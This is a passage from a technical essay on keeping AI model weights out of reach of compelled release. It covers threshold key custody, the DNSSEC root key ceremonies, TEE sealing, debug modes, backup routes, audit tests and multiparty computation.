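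AWS's *Default key policy* confirms that this is possible under ordinary settings. The policy that the AWS console creates separates key users, who can decrypt, from key administrators, who cannot. But AWS warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. Employees who manage a key's tags or aliases may also be able to control access to it.

A developer might try to lock itself out by deleting every user with access to the key. AWS calls such a key "unmanageable" and tells the customer to contact AWS Support to regain access, so a government could order the developer to do that.

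The developer could instead run its own KMS on its own machine, which removes the cloud company's access. The developer would then have to secure the connection, protect the keys and write software that verifies attestations correctly, all of which are hard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems right for an attacker in the cloud account, but the developer's own administrators can still edit the policy.

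They also warn that if anyone other than the model owner controls the KMS and is restrained only by software rules, the owner can no longer be sure that the weights are confidential. Keeping the KMS under the owner's control is good advice for preventing theft, but it is counterproductive against a legal order because it puts the KEK with the company that receives the order.

The remaining option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, where it generates the key and never exports it. RAND's top two security levels in effect require this. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for secrets, so the KMS may have to run continuously and keep the key in protected memory. With the KMS inside the TEE, the policy would be part of an attested program, and changing it would require getting the TEE to accept a different program.

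| Place | Who can change the rules | Who could carry out an order |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's KMS | The developer's administrators, possibly the cloud company | Either company |
| Developer's own machine | The developer's administrators | The developer |
| Inside the TEE | Whoever approves the TEE's programs | The same people |

In all three places, the developer keeps control unless it gives some of it away.

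### Shamir's scheme

Threshold custody divides a key or an approval among n holders so that any t of them can act but fewer than t cannot. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². It calculates modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each holder gets one value of f:

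```
Holder 1    7 + 3 + 2     =  12    remainder 12
Holder 2    7 + 6 + 8     =  21    remainder  4
Holder 3    7 + 9 + 18    =  34    remainder  0
Holder 4    7 + 12 + 32   =  51    remainder  0
Holder 5    7 + 15 + 50   =  72    remainder  4
```

The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. For every polynomial of this form, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The first three holders therefore calculate 3×12 − 3×4 + 0 = 24, which has remainder 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 3, 4 and 5, for example, calculate 10×0 − 15×0 + 6×4, which is also 24.

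Two holders can't learn anything about the secret by combining their shares. Holders 1 and 2 can calculate 3×12 − 3×4 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17, so they know that the secret is 7 plus the third share, modulo 17. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. A faster computer wouldn't help, because their two shares don't rule out any of the 17 possible secrets. For a real 32-byte key, the developer would use a prime larger than any possible key, and each share would be about as long as the key.

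Whoever chooses the polynomial sees the key, so the key should be split inside a hardware security module (HSM) or a TEE. Removing a holder is also hard. Shamir notes that a departing holder's share is gone only when the holder has made it inaccessible even to themselves. The developer can issue new shares of the same key from a new polynomial, and these do not combine with the old ones. But three former holders who kept their old shares could still recover the key.

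### Key, signature or policy

Holders can split the key itself, the power to sign with it, or the power to approve policy changes, and each option leaves a different weak point.

If the key is divided, some machine has to put it back together. Shamir describes a company whose cheque-signing device accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Someone who had tampered with the device could keep a copy of the key.

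If several parties divide signing power, each computes part of a signature from its share of the signing key, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. This is a simple case of computing on shares. The developer could use such signatures to approve programs. But the key management service would still hold the whole key-encryption key, and it would have to enforce the rule that it accepts only signed programs.

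Dividing the approval of policy changes is the easiest arrangement to run, because servers get their keys automatically and the holders act only when someone wants to approve a new program or change another condition. But software on the KMS counts the votes, so an operator who can replace that software can change the policy without them.

A stronger design for the running example would have five organisations each run a small key service that holds one share of the DEK. A starting server would send its attestation to all five. Each service would check the attestation against its own policy before encrypting its share with the server's fresh public key, and the TEE would combine any three shares to recover the DEK. No organisation would see the DEK, and releases could still be automatic. To approve a program that exports the weights, the developer would have to persuade three organisations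 to change their policies. This protection would require the developer to have created the DEK inside protected hardware and kept no copy.

### The cost in availability

Requiring more holders to release the key makes a release harder to compel but a lockout more likely. Suppose each of five holders is independently reachable 95 percent of the time. All five are reachable 0.95⁵ = 77.4 percent of the time, exactly four 20.4 percent, and exactly three 2.1 percent, so a 3-of-5 rule works 99.9 percent of the time.

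| Holders required | Chance of success | Holders who can block by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | Over 99.99% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 1 |

The 5-of-5 rule lets one honest holder stop an unlawful or dangerous release, but one illness, lost password or bankruptcy also stops the developer from starting a server. The 3-of-5 rule looks like a reasonable compromise, though these figures would be too optimistic if one event could make several holders unreachable at once.

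### Choosing the holders

Shamir recommends threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which does not describe five employees of one developer. Requiring any three of them to act together to release the key hinders a thief, as a two-person rule does. But if all five are under one court, it offers little more protection against compulsion than relying on one employee, because the company can instruct them all and replace anyone who refuses.

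Counting the governments that would have to cooperate is more useful than counting the holders. Suppose two of the five holders are in the United States and the others are in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil. The American government can order two of them directly and needs help from only one more country. If all five are in different countries, it needs help from two. A developer's foreign subsidiary may not add another government to the count, because the developer's home government may be able to control the subsidiary through the parent company.

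Holders must also be able to refuse a request in practice. If the developer pays a holder's whole income and can end the contract at a week's notice, it can probably replace that holder too. Holders must also understand the request, because someone who cannot examine a program, or hire a person who can, will tend to approve whatever the developer submits.

Independent holders could also misuse their power. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three of them could block every future release, on principle, for money or because their governments told them to. The developer would be giving them partial control over a business with 1,000 servers, which is probably the main commercial objection to the arrangement.

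### The Internet's root key

The best-known working example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the address for a name such as example.org. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let software detect forged answers. Trust in those signatures depends on one root key. The IANA team at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates Internet names, manages that key.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes meetings, usually four a year, at which participants use the root key to sign the working keys for a three-month period. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the root key sits in an HSM that needs credentials from three of seven "crypto officers". The officers must come from separate organisations and may not be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the company that handles the routine signing. Enough of them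 must stay in the room while the HSM is active.

A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can recover the key together. Each member must prove every year that they still have their share.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a country beside each holder's name. The seven officers for the eastern site are each listed under a different country, as are the seven for the western site. One of these 14 officers and two of the seven recovery holders are listed under the United States. No government can therefore assemble a quorum of either kind from holders listed under its own country.

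Both sites are in the United States, however, one in Virginia and one in California. According to slides from RIPE NCC (2020), the European Internet registry, the officers' smart cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home only the mechanical key to a box. Under IANA's policy, every card has the same published PIN. Someone who controlled the building could drill open the boxes and take the cards without the officers. ICANN (2020) noted in its slides that staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned, and that the sites were designed to allow key operations in a disaster without the minimum number of officers.

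### Two emergencies in 2020

In February 2020, a safe would not open the day before a ceremony. Drilling out the lock took about 20 hours, according to IANA's head, Kim Davies, whose account Kühne gives in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. The ceremony then went ahead.

The pandemic was a harder test because it kept all the officers away at once. If each officer were independently available 95 percent of the time, fewer than three of seven would be available about six times in a million. IANA normally calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case flights are late, but calling extra officers could not help when nobody could travel. The forty-first ceremony, in April 2020, took place with no officers physically present.

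Four of them handed their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that separate staff members in the Los Angeles area held the credentials, that the ICANN board approved the plan, and that anyone could watch the ceremony online. A month earlier, when IANA raised such options, including drilling the boxes, Myasoedov replied on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model.

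IANA's choice seems sensible given the circumstances. The officers who took part agreed to the transfer, and the public could watch. But for one day, employees of one organisation in one American state could meet a quorum designed to represent several countries. A developer's contract with its key holders would also need a rule for when holders are absent, and if that rule lets staff stand in for them, a government can try to use it.

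The root key system also has a different purpose, which is to let outsiders detect misuse. It does this well, with witnesses, auditors and live video, but it does not prevent ICANN from acting without the officers. For model weights, detection would come too late, because a single secret release of the DEK could be enough to expose them.

A signing key is also easier to replace than a decryption key. ICANN switched to a new root key in October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old one. Up-to-date software will then stop trusting the old key, so a stolen copy will lose most of its value. But if someone has saved the encrypted weights, the old DEK will still decrypt them even after the developer has moved every server to a new DEK.

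Even this replacement came later than planned. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, write that the original plan was to change the key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. The pandemic disrupted that schedule, and ICANN then had to retire a key generated in 2023 because its HSMs had reached the end of their support.

### After the key has left

A quorum decides whether a server gets the key, but has no direct control over what happens next. The root key stays inside its HSM and only signatures come out, but the DEK goes to a server, which decrypts the weights and keeps them readable in memory for weeks. During those weeks, an order can go to the people who run the server, and the holders may never hear of it.

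The developer could reduce this exposure with **key leases**. The program would receive permission for, say, 24 hours, and would have to erase both the DEK and the weights unless the holders renewed that permission. If they refused, all 1,000 servers would stop within a day. This would work only if the host could not slow down the program's clock and the developer could not approve a version that ignored the deadline.

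A lease is useful if a government seizes running servers and the program has no way to export the weights. The government could use the model only until the lease expired, unless it broke into the hardware first. A lease doesn't help if the program can export the weights, because the export would finish long before the lease expired. Leases can also limit an order to run the model, but only if the holders learn of the order and are willing to cut off the developer's other customers.

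Short leases can also cause outages when holders are absent. If holders must renew the lease every day, with the same 95 percent availability, renewal would fail about once every two years and four months under a 3-of-5 rule, every 44 days under a 4-of-5 rule, and every four or five days under a 5-of-5 rule. The developer could avoid most failures by starting renewal several hours before the deadline and retrying.

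To keep real control, holders would have to issue each renewal when it is due and check that nothing has changed. It might be tempting to collect renewals in advance, as IANA does with signatures. IANA's policy limits each signature to 21 days, but one ceremony produces enough for three months. In April 2020, the staff produced enough for nine months, and the policy allowed the operator to keep the later ones until they were needed. Anyone holding nine months of renewals would in effect have a nine-month lease.

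**Offline keys** work better for weights that nobody is using. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS disconnected for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. With 33 restarts a day, the example's serving key would hardly ever be offline. But the twenty old checkpoints and the 2 TB original could stay locked for months, and holders could meet in person for each fine-tuning run. This would leave far fewer readable copies within reach of an order. The developer must not be able to reconnect the KMS alone, because an order could then compel it to do so.

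### How a nominal quorum shows itself

A system may list five keyholders and require three shares to release the key, yet one person can still release it alone if they control three shares. Shamir describes a company that openly allows this. Signing a cheque takes three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Three ordinary executives can therefore sign together, while the president can sign alone. An auditor should count how many shares each person controls, including through assistants, backup devices and shared passwords.

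The most common way around an approval threshold is probably an administrator who can change the membership. Suppose a KMS needs approval from three of five holders to accept a new program, but one administrator can remove holders and add accounts. If ordered to release the key, that administrator could add three accounts, approve the program from each of them and restore the original list. The log would contain three valid approvals. Changes to the membership, the threshold, the KMS software and the recovery procedure should therefore need approval from at least as many holders as releasing the key does.

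The auditor can test this by asking one administrator to try each change on a copy of the system. On AWS, the test would have to include a request to AWS Support and the account's root user, which AWS says nobody can delete without closing the account. With outside organisations, it would include the contracts, since a developer that can replace three holders with its own employees can meet the quorum by itself.

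An auditor can also learn from past approvals. If the holders have approved 200 programs, each within minutes, and have never asked a question or refused a program, they are probably not examining them. Separate logs kept by each holder would show whether the developer's record is complete. The auditor should ask how the service recovered the last time three holders were unavailable, because if it restarted while they were still unavailable, someone had another way to get the key.

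## Backups, debugging and hardware replacement as ways to reach the weights

There is usually a good reason to have a second way to get the key. Machines break, software crashes and staff lock themselves out, and a developer that has spent heavily on a model will want to be sure it can recover the weights. But staff can also use that recovery method if they are ordered to.

### A failure every three hours

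Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and roughly 78 percent of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *MoFa* (2025) explains that the GPUs work so closely in step that one failure can halt the whole job, which then has to resume from the latest checkpoint.

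Newer figures also suggest frequent faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's ByteRobust system, which detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 less obvious ones in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Since 97 percent of the time was still spent on useful training, most of those failures can't have stopped a run for long, so the count isn't comparable with Meta's. Smaller jobs also fail often, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's average of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

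In the running example, each restart of training has to decrypt a 12 TB checkpoint. People could in theory approve each decryption, but waiting for them would slow training substantially. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* says automated recovery kept Meta's effective training time above 90 percent, so Meta lost less than 130 of the 1,296 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption. A half-hour wait for approval at each of the 419 unexpected restarts would have added about 210 hours. The approvers would also have had to respond about eight times a day, including at night.

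Some projects handle restarts by hand. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a much smaller effort than the running example, in which staff queued a new job after every error. At the scale of the running example, software has to approve restarts, and someone has to maintain that software.

How much this person could give a government depends on how the restart software is designed. If it stores a credential that can fetch the checkpoint key, its maintainer can fetch the key for any purpose. A safer design gives the software no secrets. The software then only starts the machines, and each machine has to attest to the key service before it gets the key. The maintainer can restart the approved training program without being able to read a checkpoint.

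Planned interruptions are harder to automate safely because some of them change the approved software. Meta had about six a week. Key holders could probably review that many, but each review would delay the training run, and the developer would be tempted to have the key service accept anything the developer had signed.

### Sealing data to a machine and a program

A program protected by Intel's SGX needs to save secrets to disk so that it can continue after a power cut. It does this with a method Intel (2016) calls sealing. The processor calculates a key from secrets in its fuses and from the program's identity, and the program encrypts its data with that key. After a restart, the same program on the same machine gets the same key, so nobody has to store the key. Intel writes that it does not know one of the fused secrets, which should prevent Intel from calculating the key.

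The developer chooses what counts as the program's identity:

```
Exact program:   key = f(machine's secrets, hash of the program)
Signer:          key = f(machine's secrets, hash of the signer's public key)
```

*TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, gives Intel's names for the two identities, MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER. They lead to different results when something changes:

| What tries to open the data | Sealed to the exact program | Sealed to the signer |
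|---|---|---|
| The same program after a restart | Opens | Opens |
| A new version with one bug fixed | Stays closed | Opens |
| A different program by the same signer | Stays closed | Opens |
| The same program on another machine | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| A debugging build | Stays closed | Stays closed |

Sealing to the signer makes updates easy, and Intel's simplified sealing function does it by default. But a developer under orders could write a short program that unseals the data and prints it, sign the program and run it on the same machine. The developer would not have to edit a policy or get anyone's approval.

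Sealing to the exact program prevents this but makes every update dangerous, because the new version can't read the old version's data. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) describes one solution, in which the new version requests the data from the old one before replacing it. The old version then needs a rule for recognising a legitimate successor. If it accepts any program the developer has signed, the result is the same as sealing to the signer. If it requires approval from three of five outside holders, the developer can't update the program alone.

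The handover also fails if the old version stops working before it passes on the data. For components that suddenly lose their authority, the DECENT paper proposes sealing the data under a key that certain "recovery components" can also receive. This prevents data loss by giving another program access, so whoever approves recovery components can decide who reads the data.

A key service on another machine presents the same choice. Its policy can list exact measurements, which someone has to update with every release, or it can accept any program with a particular signature. An auditor should find out which rule the developer uses, because both fit the description "only approved software can get the key".

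### Moving to new hardware

Sealing also ties data to a machine, so replacing hardware can make the data unreadable. On Intel's community forum, a customer called brenzi described a program that had sealed "very important data" to its signer on a server with a single Xeon processor. The cloud company replaced a damaged motherboard and kept the processor, but the program could no longer open the data. Another forum member explained that this type of server uses random keys for the whole platform, which were stored on the old motherboard. The member saw no way to recover the data without a backup of those keys, and even a backup might not have worked.

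A developer that sealed the only copy of its weight key to one such server could lose the model if the motherboard broke, so it needs a way to move the key to another machine. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) argues that protected programs need secure migration because leaving their saved state behind could lose data or undermine the protection.

For a government seeking the weights, the procedure for admitting replacement machines could be more useful than any one server. Suppose the developer replaces 5 percent of its 8,000 serving GPUs each year. It adds 400 chips a year to the approved list, more than one a day, and probably leaves the job to a technician or an inventory program. Such routine approval would be harmless if every new machine also had to attest that it was running the approved serving program, because a machine that passed the check could only serve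 the model. It would be dangerous if being on the list were enough to get the key, or if a machine came with a forged attestation and the list was the last safeguard.

Discarded GPUs are a smaller concern, because they wipe their memory between sessions and lose anything left in it when the power is off. The server's disks still hold the encrypted model, so the developer should check that nobody saved a decryption key on the same disks.

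### Backup keys and emergency accounts

The developer can keep backups of the encrypted weights almost anywhere. A backup of the key is much more sensitive, because it has to work when the normal key service does not, and it often bypasses that service's checks. For example, if three executives can rebuild the key on a laptop from printed shares, they can read the model without attestation, even if the normal service would never release the key to a laptop. The recovery procedure should instead restore the key inside a new protected key service with the same rules.

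Restoring a backup of the key service's settings can also restore old permissions. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* notes that sealing does not by itself stop someone from replacing the sealed data with an older copy. Suppose the developer removes three key holders in March and seals the new list. An operator who restores February's list could let those three approve a release again. A hardware counter can detect the older copy, but SGX's counters are tied to one machine, so a replacement machine would need another way to determine which list is current.

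Many companies also keep an emergency administrator account, with its password in a safe, for when the normal login system is down. In most emergencies, staff only need to stop, start or move servers, and the account can allow this without letting anyone read the weights. A fault in the checks themselves is harder to handle. When NVIDIA's repairs made genuine GPUs fail attestation, a developer with many affected servers would have had good reason to skip the check until an update arrived. If the emergency account lets staff skip the check, an order can require the developer to use that account.

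Nertney and Mandakolathur describe another emergency way into a server, the baseboard management controller. Technicians can use this small separate computer to control the server's power, firmware, screen and keyboard. They warn that the effects "can be catastrophic" if the wrong person gets in. NVIDIA's protected GPUs block the controller from customers' data and show it only basic health information. But Gu and colleagues note that someone using the controller can change the GPU's confidential computing settings, which matters the next time the server starts.

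### NVIDIA's developer mode

Engineers find slow or faulty code by observing it as it runs, which protected hardware is supposed to prevent. The H100's protection can therefore be set to a developer mode for debugging, as well as to "on" or "off". NVIDIA describes this mode as using the same workflow as the protected mode but with "security protections disabled". The mode also turns on performance counters, which record how the chip is being used and could reveal something about the data.

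Nertney and Mandakolathur make developer mode sound safer, writing that all the encryption paths stay on and only the counters become available. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) offer a likely explanation for the difference in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft. They say the protections are off but the driver still sends data along the same paths. The GPU may therefore still receive encrypted transfers while its memory is unprotected. A developer should assume that whoever controls the host can read weights loaded in this mode.

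An administrator can't switch a GPU into developer mode to inspect a model while it is running. The host must set the mode before the GPU starts, and changing it requires a reset that erases the GPU's memory and all session keys. The server must then request the weight key again, and the key service can refuse because a GPU in developer mode fails attestation.

This protection fails if the serving software doesn't require attestation. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready for work, so a program that checked only this mark would load the weights. An engineer could also have added an exception to the key service while investigating a bug and forgotten to remove it.

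Apple and Intel handle debugging more strictly than NVIDIA. *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016), a slide deck by Apple's head of security engineering, explains that Apple can "demote" an ordinary iPhone for debugging. Demotion erases the operating system and gives the phone's security processor a different identity key, so the phone can't open the user's old data. Intel's *Video Series* describes a similar rule for SGX, which includes the debugging setting when it calculates the sealing key. In both cases debugging changes the key, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a rule in the key service to keep the weights out of developer mode, and someone may be able to edit that rule.

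For most speed tests, the developer could fill a model of the same size with random numbers and leave the real weights locked, but some faults appear only with the real weights. According to NVIDIA's release notes, its profiling tools also don't work in the protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs, so engineers using those servers have a reason to keep an unprotected copy. Crash reports can also expose the weights, because many systems can save a failed program's memory to disk, and the program that loads the model may have weights in its memory when it fails.

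### Research on the model's internals

Interpretability researchers often record activations, the numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next. These look less sensitive than weights, but someone who can choose a layer's input and read its exact output can work out the weights. The small table from the first section shows how:

```
W = | 2  1 |     input (1, 0) gives output (2, 0), the first column
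    | 0  3 |     input (0, 1) gives output (1, 3), the second column
```

Two tests reveal the whole table. A layer with 10,000 inputs would need 10,000 tests, which is little work for a computer. Researchers commonly use tools that insert chosen values into the middle of a model, and the same tools could run these tests. Even if researchers can record only the layer's inputs and outputs on ordinary prompts, they can usually recover the weights by solving equations, as long as the prompts vary enough and the records are precise.

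A limit on exported data would still slow this down. At one two-byte output per weight, extracting the example's model would require exporting about 2 TB of activations, twice the size of its weights. That would take 2,000 months under the 1 GB monthly allowance that RAND suggests for a researcher. But the developer sets the allowance and could raise it if ordered to, so an auditor should treat any tool that exports raw activations as a slow way to export the weights.

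A researcher might use a weight-editing tool to change a few weights and find out what makes the model refuse a request. The same tool could remove many of the model's refusals for a government, without any weights leaving the protected hardware.

The developer could allow only approved analysis programs that run inside the protected hardware and return short summaries. Researchers could develop their methods on a smaller model and submit finished code for the large one. This would be slow and would make unexpected results harder to follow up. It might also make the model less safe if researchers miss a dangerous behaviour they would have found with direct access.

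### Apple and the blender

Apple chose to give up administrative access to a system that protects users' passwords. Its iCloud Keychain copies passwords between a user's devices and keeps an encrypted backup in case the user loses every device. To recover the backup, the user enters a security code, often the phone's passcode. Such codes are easy to guess, so Apple had to limit guesses in a way that its own staff could not override.

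Groups of HSMs allow ten failed attempts on each backup, then destroy the record that unlocks it. Krstić explains that separate backups on five HSMs would have given an attacker 50 guesses instead of ten. The five therefore share one key, and a majority must agree on the number of failures before an attempt can go ahead.

Administrators with a set of smart cards could have loaded new code into the HSMs and removed the limit. Three organisations within Apple kept the cards in separate safes, in tamper-evident bags. Before the system went into use, members of all three met, checked the serial numbers and put the cards through a blender. They then attested that the cards had not signed any other code for the HSMs and that they knew of no other way to change it. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* adds that the HSMs delete their private key if anyone tries to alter the firmware or access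 the key.

Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, rejected some commentators' view that the vault proved Apple could build secure access for the police. *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016) explains that police access would require keeping the cards, and someone would have to guard them, check each request and decide how to answer other countries. Apple avoided these tasks by destroying the cards, but a developer that keeps a recovery key for its model would have to do them all.

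Outsiders still have to take Apple's word that no other cards exist, and the HSMs may have flaws that nobody has found. Apple can also change the system, but MacSurfer reports that to do so it has to build a new set of HSMs and send out an update that connects users' devices to it. A government could try to order Apple to build a new set with weaker rules. That might expose backups that users made afterwards, but the old HSMs would still protect earlier backups.

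### What the blender would cost a model developer

Apple could take the risk of destroying the cards because the HSMs protect only a backup. If the HSMs delete their key, Apple notifies the affected users, who can enrol again from devices that still have their passwords. Only someone who had also lost every device would lose the passwords. A developer that had removed every other readable copy of its weights would have no copy to restore from and would have to repeat the training. The 54 days of training in Meta's report alone amount to 21 million GPU-hours.

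The main risk would be a fault that affects all the HSMs at once, such as a firmware bug or a false tamper alarm. The developer couldn't fix a firmware bug after destroying the cards. Separate breakdowns are much less likely to disable every HSM. If each of five HSMs had a 2 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, the chance of all five failing that month would be about three in a billion.

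It also couldn't change which programs may receive the key. The HSMs would keep accepting the originally approved serving program and firmware, even if someone later found a flaw in them, and would reject all later versions and new generations of GPU. The model would therefore last only as long as its original hardware and software. That might be acceptable for a finished model the developer expects to retire in a year or two, but probably not for one it wants to keep fine-tuning.

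### Choosing what to recover

A developer can keep no recovery key and retrain if it loses the model. This leaves no recovery key for a government to demand, but retraining takes months and the new model will behave somewhat differently. The developer would also have to keep the training data and code, and a government could demand these or try to order the developer to train a similar model outside the protected hardware.

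**Quorum recovery** lets several independent holders restore the key together. It suits disasters better than daily restarts because the holders can take a day or two to meet in person and examine the request. The protection it gives depends on who the holders are and whether they can refuse.

**Delayed and publicly logged recovery** adds a warning before a key is restored. The backup key service could publish each request in logs kept by several outside organisations, wait 14 days, and then restore the key only inside an approved program. The developer could not use this route secretly, even under a gag order, unless it could also change the service, its clock or the logs. The delay would give the developer and the holders time to go to court, but it would not stop a government willing to act in public and wait.

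If the developer had to use this procedure once every ten years, a 14-day outage would take up only 0.4 percent of its operating time. But two weeks without service could drive away many customers, so the developer would want several key services in different places, any of which could keep the model running. For a valuable model, requiring both a quorum and a public delay seems the best compromise, with automated restarts limited to programs that the holders have already approved.

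### Staging a loss

An auditor can test these arrangements by asking staff to recover a dummy model, which is a file of random numbers the same size as the real one. The developer encrypts this file and puts it through the same key service, backups and approvals as the real model, so the test doesn't expose any real weights.

1. The auditor chooses a loss without warning the staff, such as the whole key service, one data center or every administrator's password.
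2. The staff on duty try to get the model running again, while the auditor records every account, credential, file and outside company they use.
3. For each of these, the auditor asks who could have used it to read the weights or to start a program that could.
4. The staff try again without the outside key holders, as if the holders had refused.

For the running example, part of the record might look like this:

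| Recovery step | Who carried it out | Could they have read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart servers through their management controllers | Two technicians | No, if the key service refuses developer mode |
| Install a new key service | A release engineer | Yes, if the backup accepts a modified version |
| Restore the key | Three of five outside holders | Only together, and only outside the protected service |
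| Add 40 replacement GPUs to the approved list | An inventory program | No, if the GPUs' servers must also attest to the approved program |
| Skip a check that rejected new firmware | An engineer with the emergency account | Yes |

The last row would disprove a claim that the developer can't reach its weights, even if the outside holders followed every rule. Removing the emergency account's power to skip the check would close that route, and the staff would then have to repeat the exercise without that power.

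If the staff succeed in the fourth step, the holders' refusal doesn't protect the weights. If they fail, the developer may have closed every route, or the staff may know of one they didn't use. The auditor should then ask the executives what they would do if the real model disappeared that night. Executives who have accepted that risk should have a budget and a schedule for retraining. If the executives have neither and aren't worried, the auditor should look for another copy.

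## Splitting the weights so that no single party can read them

In every design so far, a server has the whole model in readable form while it answers questions. Multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this by splitting each weight into shares that look like random numbers and giving one share to each of several parties. The parties then calculate the model's answer together without reassembling the weights. Of the techniques open to a developer, MPC comes closest to end-to-end encryption, because none of the companies doing the work can read the data it holds.

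The cipher in the first section hid a table of weights by adding a second, secret table to it. A machine with both the sum and the secret table had the weights. If one company holds the sum and another holds the secret table, each can multiply its own table by the user's input, and neither has the weights. But both companies would still see the input, and the method would still fail at the steps between multiplications. MPC solves both problems by keeping the input and all intermediate results in shares too.

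### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Suppose the weight is 6 and the input is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Each number is the sum of two shares:

```
               Party 1    Party 2    Sum    Modulo 101
weight w          40         67      107         6
input x           90         15      105         4
```

Party 1's 40 could belong to any weight from 0 to 100, so it reveals nothing.

The parties can add the two secret numbers without exchanging messages. Party 1 adds its shares, 40 and 90, to get 130, which is 29 modulo 101. Party 2 adds 67 and 15 to get 82. The sum of 29 and 82 is 111, which is 10 modulo 101, the same as 6 + 4.

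Multiplication is harder because (40 + 67) × (90 + 15) includes 40 × 15 and 67 × 90, and no party has both numbers in either product. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple. Before the calculation starts, someone picks two random numbers, here a = 5 and b = 9, works out their product, c = 45, and gives each party a share of all three:

```
               Party 1    Party 2    Sum    Modulo 101
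a                 30         76      106         5
b                 50         60      110         9
c                 20         25       45        45
```

1. Party 1 calculates 40 − 30 = 10 and party 2 calculates 67 − 76 = −9. They exchange these results and learn that w − a = 1.
2. They do the same for the input. Party 1 has 90 − 50 = 40 and party 2 has 15 − 60 = −45, so x − b = −5.
3. They now know that w = a + 1 and x = b − 5, so wx = ab − 5a + b − 5. Party 1 calculates 20 − 5×30 + 50 − 5 = −85, which is 16 modulo 101. Party 2 calculates 25 − 5×76 + 60 = −295, which is 8. Only one of them subtracts the final 5.

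The new shares, 16 and 8, add up to 24, which is 6 × 4. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the same exchange between a user and a model provider.

The parties can safely reveal w − a and x − b because neither of them knows a or b. But they must not use the same a to hide a different weight. If they reused a and the next weight were 8, they would see w − a change from 1 to 3 and learn that the second weight is larger by 2.

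### Why softmax costs more than multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplication by large tables of weights, which MPC handles fairly well. One triple can cover a whole table. Since the weights stay the same while the model is in service, the parties can reveal the masked table once and then exchange only masked inputs. For a table of 100 million weights, with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, each party sends only 10,000 numbers per token.

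Comparisons take much more work. Party 1's share of 6 is 40, but 40 could equally be its share of 60, so it cannot tell whether a hidden number is above or below 50. The parties have to convert the number into shared bits and exchange messages back and forth as they work through them.

Softmax needs many such steps. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and models use it in every layer to set how much attention each token gives to the others. It finds the largest score, subtracts it from all the scores, takes exponentials and divides by their total. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exponential of x with (1 + x/32)³², which takes five successive squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of the correct 0.368. It also replaces the many divisions with one reciprocal and a series of multiplications.

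A newer method, function secret sharing, does much of this work in advance. A dealer prepares keys that let each server evaluate its part of a comparison almost alone. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used this method with two servers. In tests on BERT-Base, a small language model with 110 million parameters, it spent 42 percent of its time on softmax and similar steps, compared with 56 percent for the earlier system Sigma, and its total time was shorter.

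### Measured speeds

PUMA was the first MPC system to run a model with seven billion parameters, and its title refers to inference "in five minutes". In the detailed tests, its three servers took 200 seconds and exchanged 1.8 GB of data to produce one token with LLaMA-7B from an eight-token prompt. BumbleBee, a two-party system from the same year, took 832 seconds with the same model, according to a table in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025).

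Two-server systems that use GPUs and function secret sharing have since cut this to seconds. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Sigma (2024) ran LLaMA-7B in 6.1 to 10.9 seconds, and their own system was 9 to 22 percent faster. The times below are for one pass through the model, which produces the first token of an answer.

| System | Model | Parties | Network | Prompt | Time to one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
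| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 3, without GPUs | 0.1 ms round trip | 8 tokens | 200 s |
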